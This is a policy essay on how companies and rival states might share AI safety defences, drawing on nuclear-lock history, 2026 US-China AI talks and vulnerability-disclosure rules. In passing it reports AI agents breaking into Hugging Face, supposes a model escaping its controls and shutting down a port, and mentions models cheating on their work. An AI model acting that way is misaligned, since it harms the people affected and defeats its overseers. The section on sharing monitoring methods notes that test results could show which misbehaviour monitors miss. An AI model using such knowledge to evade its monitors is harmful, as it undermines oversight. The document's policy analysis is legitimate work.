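A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters the right code. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. Many of the weapons were at allied bases, and officials worried that allied soldiers or a rogue American officer could use one without permission.

The Americans also wanted the Soviet Union to have locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the safeguards the United States was adopting, partly for a Soviet audience. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" for the locks, but the study they cite, Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), describes only openness about the general concept.

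Early coded locks for warheads were simple enough that a competent weapons engineer could build one from the idea alone. The Soviet Union did develop its own controls, though it is hard to know how much the American hint contributed. Later American locks were part of the weapon's inner design, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, so explaining them in detail would have revealed far more.

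After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States feared that extremists might steal a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It reportedly spent about $100 million over six years to help protect the arsenal, on things like helicopters, night-vision equipment, fences and training. American officials also considered sharing the locks used on American nuclear weapons. They decided against it because the technology could have revealed how those weapons worked, and because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Pakistan does not count as a nuclear state, restricts such help.

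Pakistani officials also had doubts. They would not show the Americans where the weapons were, and they feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. A fence raised neither problem, because it protected a weapon without touching it and the Pakistanis could see everything it did.

The largest programme began as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The United States helped remove warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and it supplied Russia with safer railway wagons, fences and alarms. From 1994, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on protecting and counting nuclear material, and had to explain things that no manual covered.

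American critics complained that this aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons, a financial version of risk compensation. Russia also kept Americans away from some warhead sites, so they could not always check what happened to the equipment they had sent. Russia ended most of the joint work in 2014, after its seizure of Crimea, but the earlier improvements remained.

Russia in the 1990s was short of money and wanted help, so helping it is a weaker precedent than the 1962 speech for helping a rich and confident rival such as China today.

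### An idea, a tested method and working code

The nuclear cases suggest the form of the help matters as much as its subject. One option is for State A to share only the principle behind its monitoring tool, which might be that a second AI model should watch the first and have the power to stop it. This reveals very little, and B's engineers can build a version that suits their own models. But B may build it badly, or may not believe it needs one.

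A tested method includes how A's engineers trained the second model, how they staged sabotage attempts and how many of those attempts the model caught. These details could spare B months of failed experiments. B would also learn about A's own monitoring. If the second model missed one staged attempt in ten, the results might show which kinds of misbehaviour A's monitors fail to detect.

Working code protects B soonest if it needs little adaptation. It is also the easiest form to misuse, since B's hackers could practise on it before attacking A, as they could with a published misuse classifier. B must worry about a backdoor, as Pakistan did. Publishing the code for everyone to inspect would ease B's fear but increase A's exposure. If the code went to a Chinese company, the company might also have to report any flaw in it to the government within two days.

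A could also comment on B's safeguards without explaining its own. From the 1970s, American scientists helped French weapons designers by listening to their plans and telling them whether they were on the right track. France was an ally, but a similar method could help a rival with safety. B could describe how it intends to monitor its models, and A could warn B if the design will fail. Each answer would still reveal a little about what A knows.

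### Which AI work carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical safety work that governments or researchers had proposed for cooperation. Besides the two kinds of capability gain, they considered whether the work would expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | A less risky version |
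|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a backdoor lets a state fake compliance | Developing the tools in the open |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state pushes a standard that favours its own companies | Writing down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build dangerous AI | Sharing general software for running tests |
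| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or show how to get more out of a model | Testing for false or biased answers |

They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they did not rule out the other two. Verification mostly confirms a claim that somebody has already made, so it need not uncover anything new. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI inspector could similarly carry a device that measures only computing power, if engineers can build one that both sides trust. Such methods are still at an early stage.

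Sharing evaluations is riskier than it sounds. Testers checking whether a model is dangerous try to get its best performance, and the techniques that work can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of how some products work. A state that wants a model with a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill to measure its progress.

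Their ranking is based on reasoning about each area, not experiments, and covers only the risks of cooperation. They deliberately left the benefits to later research. This limits what a government can conclude, because the safest exchanges may also achieve the least. For example, a protocol that records what both sides already know transfers no secrets, but neither side learns a new way to prevent an accident.

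Their list also omits risk compensation. A shared method for supervising AI models might reveal nothing sensitive and improve no model's abilities, yet encourage a government to use its models in more dangerous settings. The method would pass all four of their tests but could leave both countries worse off.

### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The two governments had some earlier agreements to build on. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

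At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models out of the hands of criminals and other non-state groups. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. The protocol is a sensible place to start, because a terrorist with a stolen model threatens both governments and neither gains from the other's poor security. But advice on how to guard a model might also help a spy steal one.

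In September, negotiators proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks took place amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

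In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an account of the speech, also reports that in September President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

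The incident channel could limit the damage after an accident, though it would not make either country's AI safer. If an American company's AI model escaped its controls and shut down a Chinese port, Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and an early warning could stop them from retaliating. To give the warning, American officials would have to admit that the company had lost control of its model, and the Chinese would ask how. The governments have not published a definition of a serious incident. Bucknall and colleagues think such a definition is one of the standards rivals could write together.

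Bessent's words would cover both nearly harmless and quite sensitive exchanges on testing. Officials could compare how long testing should last and who should see the results. They could also compare methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities, which would fall in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is only a principle. Each army can adopt it without learning anything about the other's systems, but can't easily check whether the other has adopted it. It is also hard to tell whether an officer who approves hundreds of targets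 an hour counts as "involved".

Meanwhile, the United States kept restricting China's access to the chips that run advanced AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Washington had tightened those limits just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute remained unresolved afterwards. There is a case for restricting chips while sharing safeguards, because a country short of chips has less room to respond to better safety by running more risky projects. But Chinese officials have reason to distrust safety advice from a government that is openly trying to stay ahead of them.

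Some American supporters of the talks may strengthen that suspicion. In July, former US officials argued that safety discussions would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument is a good way to persuade a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to share as little as possible. They can expect to learn about American weaknesses from the talks too.

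## Candidate rules for AI defences, tested on the same cases

American and Chinese officials have no rule for what to tell each other about AI, so they negotiate each exchange separately. Most companies that hold a defence also decide case by case. Five kinds of rule could replace these case-by-case decisions, and each has a precedent: the VEP's board, the deadlines that Google's Project Zero gives software makers, the tiers of access to Mythos, the flu framework's trade of samples for vaccine, and the reporting duties in China and Europe. The table gives a plausible version of each for AI defences.

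| Rule | Who decides | Default | Deadline | Exceptions | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Officials from several departments | Disclose | Set by the board, with regular review of anything it keeps | By vote, when a holder asks | An inspector general, reporting to the legislature |
| Fixed clock | Nobody, once the clock has started | Disclose | For example, 90 days | A short extension if a fix is nearly ready | Anyone who knows the start date |
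| Managed access | The holder or an independent body | Share with vetted recipients | None, unless the rule adds one | Higher tiers for special needs | An outside body that can read refusals and usage records |
| Reciprocal bargain | The parties, in a contract signed beforehand | Share with those who contribute | Set by the contract | A reserved share for those with nothing to offer | A body that both sides accept |
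| Legal duty | The legislature | Share with recipients named in the law | Set by the law | Written into the law | A regulator and the courts |

### Boards, and the bill that died

In May 2017, five days after WannaCry began to spread, members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, a bill to put the US review board into law. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Blake Farenthold introduced the House text, U.S. Congress' *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017* (2017).

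The bill would have made the Department of Homeland Security chair of the review board. According to FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017), the other members included the heads of the CIA, the NSA, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department. Four of those five use secret flaws or oversee agencies that do, so having a defensive agency as chair would not have guaranteed that the board favoured defence. The board would have set criteria for "whether, when, how, to whom, and to what degree" the government shared an unpublished flaw, which allowed for partial disclosure.

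According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would have required every federal agency to submit its unpublished flaws. The board would also have had to share its draft policies with Congress and the public and report every year. Homeland Security's inspector general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, would have monitored it. LegiScan's *US HB2481* records that the House version died in committee, and the Senate version never left committee either.

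Reformers got part of what they wanted without a law. In 2016 two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, called for clearer public criteria (FCW, *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures*, 2016). The 2017 charter published criteria, but a president can still rewrite them.

Neither the bill nor the charter covers defences that companies hold. If an AI company keeps a classifier to itself, no board can ask to see it. Congress would have to require companies to submit these defences, and the board would need members who understand AI training but don't work for a competitor.

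The number of cases is a problem even for flaws. Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for hacking, because AI will soon find so many more of them. If agencies submitted 3,000 flaws a year to a board that met monthly, the board would have to decide 250 at each meeting, with less than two minutes for each in an eight-hour day. One remedy is to make disclosure automatic and send the board only the flaws that an agency asks to keep. If agencies asked to keep 5%, the board would hear 150 cases a year and could spend more than half an hour on each.

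Another candidate rule is to make disclosure decisions in batches. Just Security discusses a proposal to disclose flaws to companies in bulk, which might teach them more about the weak parts of their products. It also notes that reviewing flaws in a batch could mean less scrutiny of each one, and that the NSA might hold too few to make a batch. AI has probably made too few flaws less of a concern and reduced scrutiny more of one.

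Most of the other proposals from 2026 are about getting fixes made and installed. Melissa Hathaway, who led a cyber policy review for President Obama, wants governments, vendors and operators of essential services to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. Schneier (2026) reprinted her abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, four governments told software makers in July to acknowledge reports within two to three business days and to drop agreements that permanently bar researchers from disclosing a flaw. The VEP's charter still lets American agencies accept secrecy agreements when they buy flaws.

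### How a deadline works

With a fixed deadline, nobody has to weigh whether to disclose each flaw. Project Zero has used one since 2014. Under the version it adopted in 2021, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If the vendor misses it, Project Zero publishes immediately, although a vendor that has nearly finished can get 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

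The deadline seems to have put useful pressure on large vendors. They took 52 days on average to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, though some were also getting faster for other reasons.

Google plans to cut the 90-day deadline to 30 days by January 2028. How much this helps depends on how soon somebody else would find the flaw. At the RAND study's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery is about 1.4% in 90 days and 0.5% in 30, so the shorter deadline gains little. Cheap AI searches might raise the rate to 60% a year, in which case the shorter deadline would cut the chance from 20% to 7%.

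Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). Confidential reports were valuable because they gave maintainers knowledge that attackers lacked. Valsorda argues that attackers can now get that knowledge from their own AI models, so embargoes matter much less than they did, and that the slow step for both sides is working out which findings are real. The argument is most convincing for flaws that an ordinary model finds easily. A flaw that took a restricted model and weeks of computing to find may still be worth keeping secret until the patch is out.

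A deadline also depends on users hearing about the flaw when the deadline expires. Many rely on the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST adds severity scores and other details to the standard catalogue of flaws. In April 2026 NIST dropped plans to analyse about 29,000 older entries because new submissions had risen by 263% since 2020, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the system. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write CISA's role in the catalogue into law after contract trouble in 2025.

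### What AI laws require companies to share

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations, but it does not require them to share those mitigations with anyone. A developer can write that it screens requests with classifiers and regularly tests those classifiers, without explaining how to build one. It may also remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

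New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires much the same. Under both laws, a mitigation is something to describe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more detail. Signatories describe their mitigations to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries where these would help to reduce risk. The code's introduction encourages companies to cooperate, but the code does not require them to share safeguards with one another. The AI Office could learn from signatories' descriptions that one company had solved a problem that three others still had, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules would generally prevent it from passing on the solution if this was a trade secret.

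Even describing a defence can spread it. Soviet officials learned from McNaughton's 1962 speech that coded locks existed. Similarly, a competitor that reads about a new kind of safeguard in a framework at least learns that somebody thought it worth building.

The duty to report accidents is also narrow. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In an analysis summarised by Lawfare, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that state laws probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in. California's law lists four kinds of reportable incident, two of which must involve death or injury. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies and state agencies agree in advance on a baseline of information so that they can respond faster.

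A bill in Congress, the American Leadership in AI Act, would add AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database and create a federal process for reporting their weaknesses. This would make it easier to share knowledge of weaknesses, but a company that fixed one would still not have to explain how.

### A server flaw that two parties have found

Suppose the NSA has spent a year reading a hostile ministry's email through the flaw in Larkmail, the imaginary email program with 40,000 users. An AI company's model then finds the same flaw.

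A review board should treat this as strong evidence. Suppose its members had thought there was a 10% chance that AI tools could find the flaw easily, in which case somebody had a 60% chance of finding it each year, and a 90% chance that it was well hidden, in which case the yearly chance was 5.7%. Their overall estimate would have been 11% a year, below the 15% at which disclosure becomes safer for Larkmail's users.

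An easy flaw is more than ten times as likely as a hidden one to be found in a given year. Now that the company has rediscovered the flaw once, the board should raise the chance that it is easy from 10% to 54%, and the chance that somebody else finds it in the next year from 11% to 35%. These increases are enough to reverse the decision.

The board may never have to make that decision, because once the company tells Larkmail's vendor, the flaw counts as publicly known under the charter and leaves the process. The danger is that the company tells the government first, perhaps through Gold Eagle, and an official asks it to wait before telling the vendor. A good version of the board rule would forbid such requests unless the board had approved them.

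Under a fixed clock, the company tells the vendor at once and publishes when the time is up, regardless of the agency's interests. Something similar seems to have happened in 2021, when, according to MIT Technology Review, Google exposed a hacking campaign that turned out to be a Western government's counterterrorism operation. If a 90-day clock had also bound the NSA, the agency would have lost access to the ministry's email nine months earlier. Few governments would accept such a rule for every flaw, but it would have protected Larkmail's users before anyone knew how easy the flaw was to find.

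Managed access helps here for only a few days. The vendor could warn large hosting companies first, as React's developers did, and then release the patch to all 40,000 organisations. If intelligence agencies are among the vetted recipients, they also learn how long their targets will stay exposed.

A reciprocal bargain does badly because the people in danger have nothing to trade. A town government that runs Larkmail cannot offer the company anything for an urgent warning, but the NSA can offer it a contract or some computing power, so bargaining might end with the company staying silent for a few months.

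A legal duty works well if it names the vendor as the first recipient. China's rule also sends the flaw to a ministry, and Europe's applies to manufacturers only after an attack. Neither rule would make an outside AI company tell Larkmail's vendor. A duty on AI companies alone would be enough in this case, even if the law exempted the NSA, because the vendor would learn of the flaw from the company's report.

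How fast Larkmail's users need to act depends on how easily attackers can exploit the flaw. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, security researcher Shah (2026) contrasts flaws such as Log4Shell and the React flaw, which attackers could exploit almost anywhere, with several recent AI-found server flaws that are largely impractical to exploit on a mass scale. Shah thinks people should patch both kinds but fears that constant alarms will make defenders slower to respond to the next truly dangerous flaw. An urgent warning is justified for Larkmail because attackers can exploit its flaw with one email and no password.

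### A classifier that competitors lack

In the next case, a company has a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons much better than its competitors' classifiers do. Developers of open-weight models have nothing comparable.

A board with a presumption of disclosure would probably order the company to publish how it built the classifier but let it keep the working copy private, because attackers could practise on it. A 90-day clock could produce the same result if it applied only to the method. If it applied to everything, the company would also have to publish the working copy on day 90, even though no patch exists to make that safe.

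Managed access fits this case better than any other. The company could give the classifier to vetted developers and hosting companies, keep a record of who has it, and hold back the list of rewordings that still get through. It would be less useful for open-weight models. If hosting companies handled 60% of the harmful requests to such a model and the classifier stopped 95% of those, harmful answers would fall by 57% at first, but a determined attacker could download the model and run it without the classifier.

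Open-weight developers might benefit more from using the classifier to filter training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed documents about biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model was much harder to retrain to help with such threats than one with ordinary safeguards. A classifier that recognises dangerous requests could probably be adapted to find such documents, and nobody could switch off the filter because it runs before the model is trained.

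A bargain is also promising, because a classifier needs fresh examples of attacks. Each developer could send in the attacks its users had tried and receive classifier updates in return, much as countries send flu samples to WHO's network. Hosting companies could join for open-weight models, since the models' developers often can't see what users ask. Both sides would have a reason to continue, because a classifier without updates would gradually stop working.

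A law could require the company to license its classifier to competitors. A less intrusive law would require every large developer to block, say, 95% of the requests in a secret government test, and let each one build or buy what it needs. The company could then charge for its classifier, and a competitor could not decline to use one. Neither law would do much about copies of open-weight models that people run privately.

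### A training method that makes models safer and more capable

Suppose another company spends $20 million developing a training method that halves how often models cheat on their work. Because its models also finish more tasks, it earns an extra $5 million a month while competitors lack the method.

A board would find this case hard because its members could agree that the method would make rivals' models safer but disagree about whether it would bring more dangerous models sooner. The questions in the VEP's charter don't help much with that disagreement, and the people best able to resolve it mostly work for the company or its rivals.

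A time limit on exclusive use is a predictable compromise between letting the company keep the method to itself and making it share at once. With six months of exclusive use, the company would earn $30 million, a profit of $10 million after the $20 million it spent, and everyone else would then get the method. Three months would be too short, since it would earn only $15 million. If it had to share at once, it would lose the whole $20 million unless a safer model was worth that much to it by itself. Patents also give a period of exclusive use, but they usually last 20 years, which is far too long in a field where companies release several models a year.

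The start date is easy to manipulate. A company could claim that a method was still an experiment while already using it in products. It could publish a hash of its notes, as Anthropic's researchers did for unpatched flaws, but this proves only that the notes existed when the hash was published. An auditor would have to read the training records to check the date.

Managed access achieves little here, because a recipient can't use the method for safety without also getting the better product. The access tiers could include government testers and groups like METR. They would learn that the problem had a solution, but they don't train the models that need it.

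Under a bargain, two companies would exchange methods of roughly equal value. Neither would lose its position, which removes much of the commercial objection. But both would build more capable models sooner, so the bargain doesn't address the concerns of anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly. It would also exclude a small developer with no methods to offer, even though its models might need the help most.

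A duty to share all safety methods would be easy to evade, because the company decides what to call its research. It could describe a method that reduces cheating only as a way to finish more tasks. A duty to keep cheating below a set limit in an outside test would be harder to evade, but companies wouldn't learn from it how to meet the limit.

### Where the rules agree

| Rule | Server flaw | Misuse classifier | Training method |
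|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Tell the vendor now | Publish the method, keep the copy | Depends on how members judge spillover |
| Fixed clock | Tell the vendor now, the public in 30 to 90 days | Publish the method on time, exempt the copy | Publish after about six months |
| Managed access | Warn large hosts first, then patch everyone | Give copies to vetted developers | Little use |
| Reciprocal bargain | Poor fit, and open to abuse | Trade updates for examples of attacks | Trade methods of similar value |
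| Legal duty | Tell the vendor within days | Require a standard of protection | Hard to define, easy to evade |

Four of the five rules require telling the vendor about the server flaw immediately. Because the choice of rule hardly affects the result, an agency would need an unusually strong case to keep such a flaw secret. All the rules can spread the classifier's protection without giving attackers a copy to practise on, though a rule that sets a deadline or imposes a duty must be drafted carefully to do so.

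The candidate rules differ most on the training method. This is the only one of the three cases where the people who need the defence are also the holder's main competitors and would gain much more than protection.

### Objections and replies

A board's criteria have no weights, so its members can defend almost any decision. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret also knows more about the flaw's value than anyone else involved. Audits would help, and Gaudion (2024) argues for them in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*. Automatic disclosure would help more, because an agency that didn't request an exception in time could no longer keep the flaw secret.

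A disclosure deadline can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Many of the open-source maintainers with a backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic are volunteers, and publishing those flaws on schedule would mostly have helped attackers. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat makes a more general objection in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), arguing that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process based on people and trust.

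A disclosure deadline doesn't have to require full publication. After 30 days, the finder could name the affected program and suggest temporary protection, but withhold the technical details until later. It could also send a ready-made patch with each report, so the volunteers would have less to do. Without any deadline, a vendor that prefers to do nothing can wait indefinitely.

Managed access gives the holder power over its competitors. Madhavi Singh has argued in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, that excluding companies from Project Glasswing might break American antitrust law, according to the May issue of Policy Pulse. But Ireland's cybersecurity centre called the limited release "responsible". American law usually lets a company choose its own customers, but rivals that agree to shut others out risk breaking the law. Publishing the criteria for access and allowing appeals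 to somebody outside the company would address much of the complaint.

A holder can also change who has access. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Google limited its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders in early September, and that Anthropic paused outside safety testing in the same period. A contract that guaranteed testers access for a year would make such changes harder.

Better open-weight models shorten the useful life of any restriction. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the best models at hacking. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher had nonetheless already used it to find new flaws in real software. A managed-access rule should therefore include an end point, such as when an open model passes the same test.

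Bargaining favours parties that already have something to offer. A reserved share, like WHO's share of vaccine under the flu framework, would help those that don't, but someone would have to fund it.

Legislatures write legal duties slowly and in general terms. Legislators in 2024 could not have anticipated a model that finds thousands of flaws in a month. A broad duty to disclose also collects secrets in one place, where thieves and intelligence services can reach them. A narrow duty to tell the party that can repair the flaw avoids most of these problems, since the secret goes only to somebody who needs it.

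### Leaving the decision to the companies

Some people think all five rules would do more harm than leaving companies alone. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace: Rethinking Cybersecurity Production in the Frontier Era* (2026) argues that companies hold back from government clearinghouses because these don't provide timely and useful information, and that the legal obstacles people complain about are a myth. It describes the clearinghouse in Trump's June order as a way to expand state control over AI.

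The record gives this view some support. React's developers hurried and the DNA-screening researchers organised a repair without any law requiring it, and Google set its own 90-day deadline. The US government, by contrast, forced a defensive tool offline in June. A company also knows its own product, so it can respond differently to a minor bug and a catastrophe, whereas a rule written in advance may require the same response to both.

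Company discretion works less well when the company is embarrassed or busy. In September 2026 attackers were exploiting unpatched flaws in NetScaler, a Citrix product that manages traffic into many organisations' networks. Kapko (2026) reported in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* that Citrix released patches only after that weekend, and that its official warning came too late for some customers. Those customers would have been better off if Citrix had been required to warn them within 24 hours, even if the first notice had said little more than "disconnect this device".

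In the successful cases, React's developers, the DNA companies and Google's flaw hunters gained little or nothing from other people staying exposed. But the company with the training method earns $5 million a month because its competitors don't know the method, so relying on its good judgement is much riskier.

A company can reduce that problem by making a public commitment. Google applies Project Zero's deadlines to its own products as well as to other vendors', so outsiders can see when it fails to follow them. An AI company could promise to publish each safety method within six months of first using it in a product, and let an auditor check the dates. This promise needs no new law and can start immediately, but the company can withdraw it as soon as a method proves valuable enough to keep secret.
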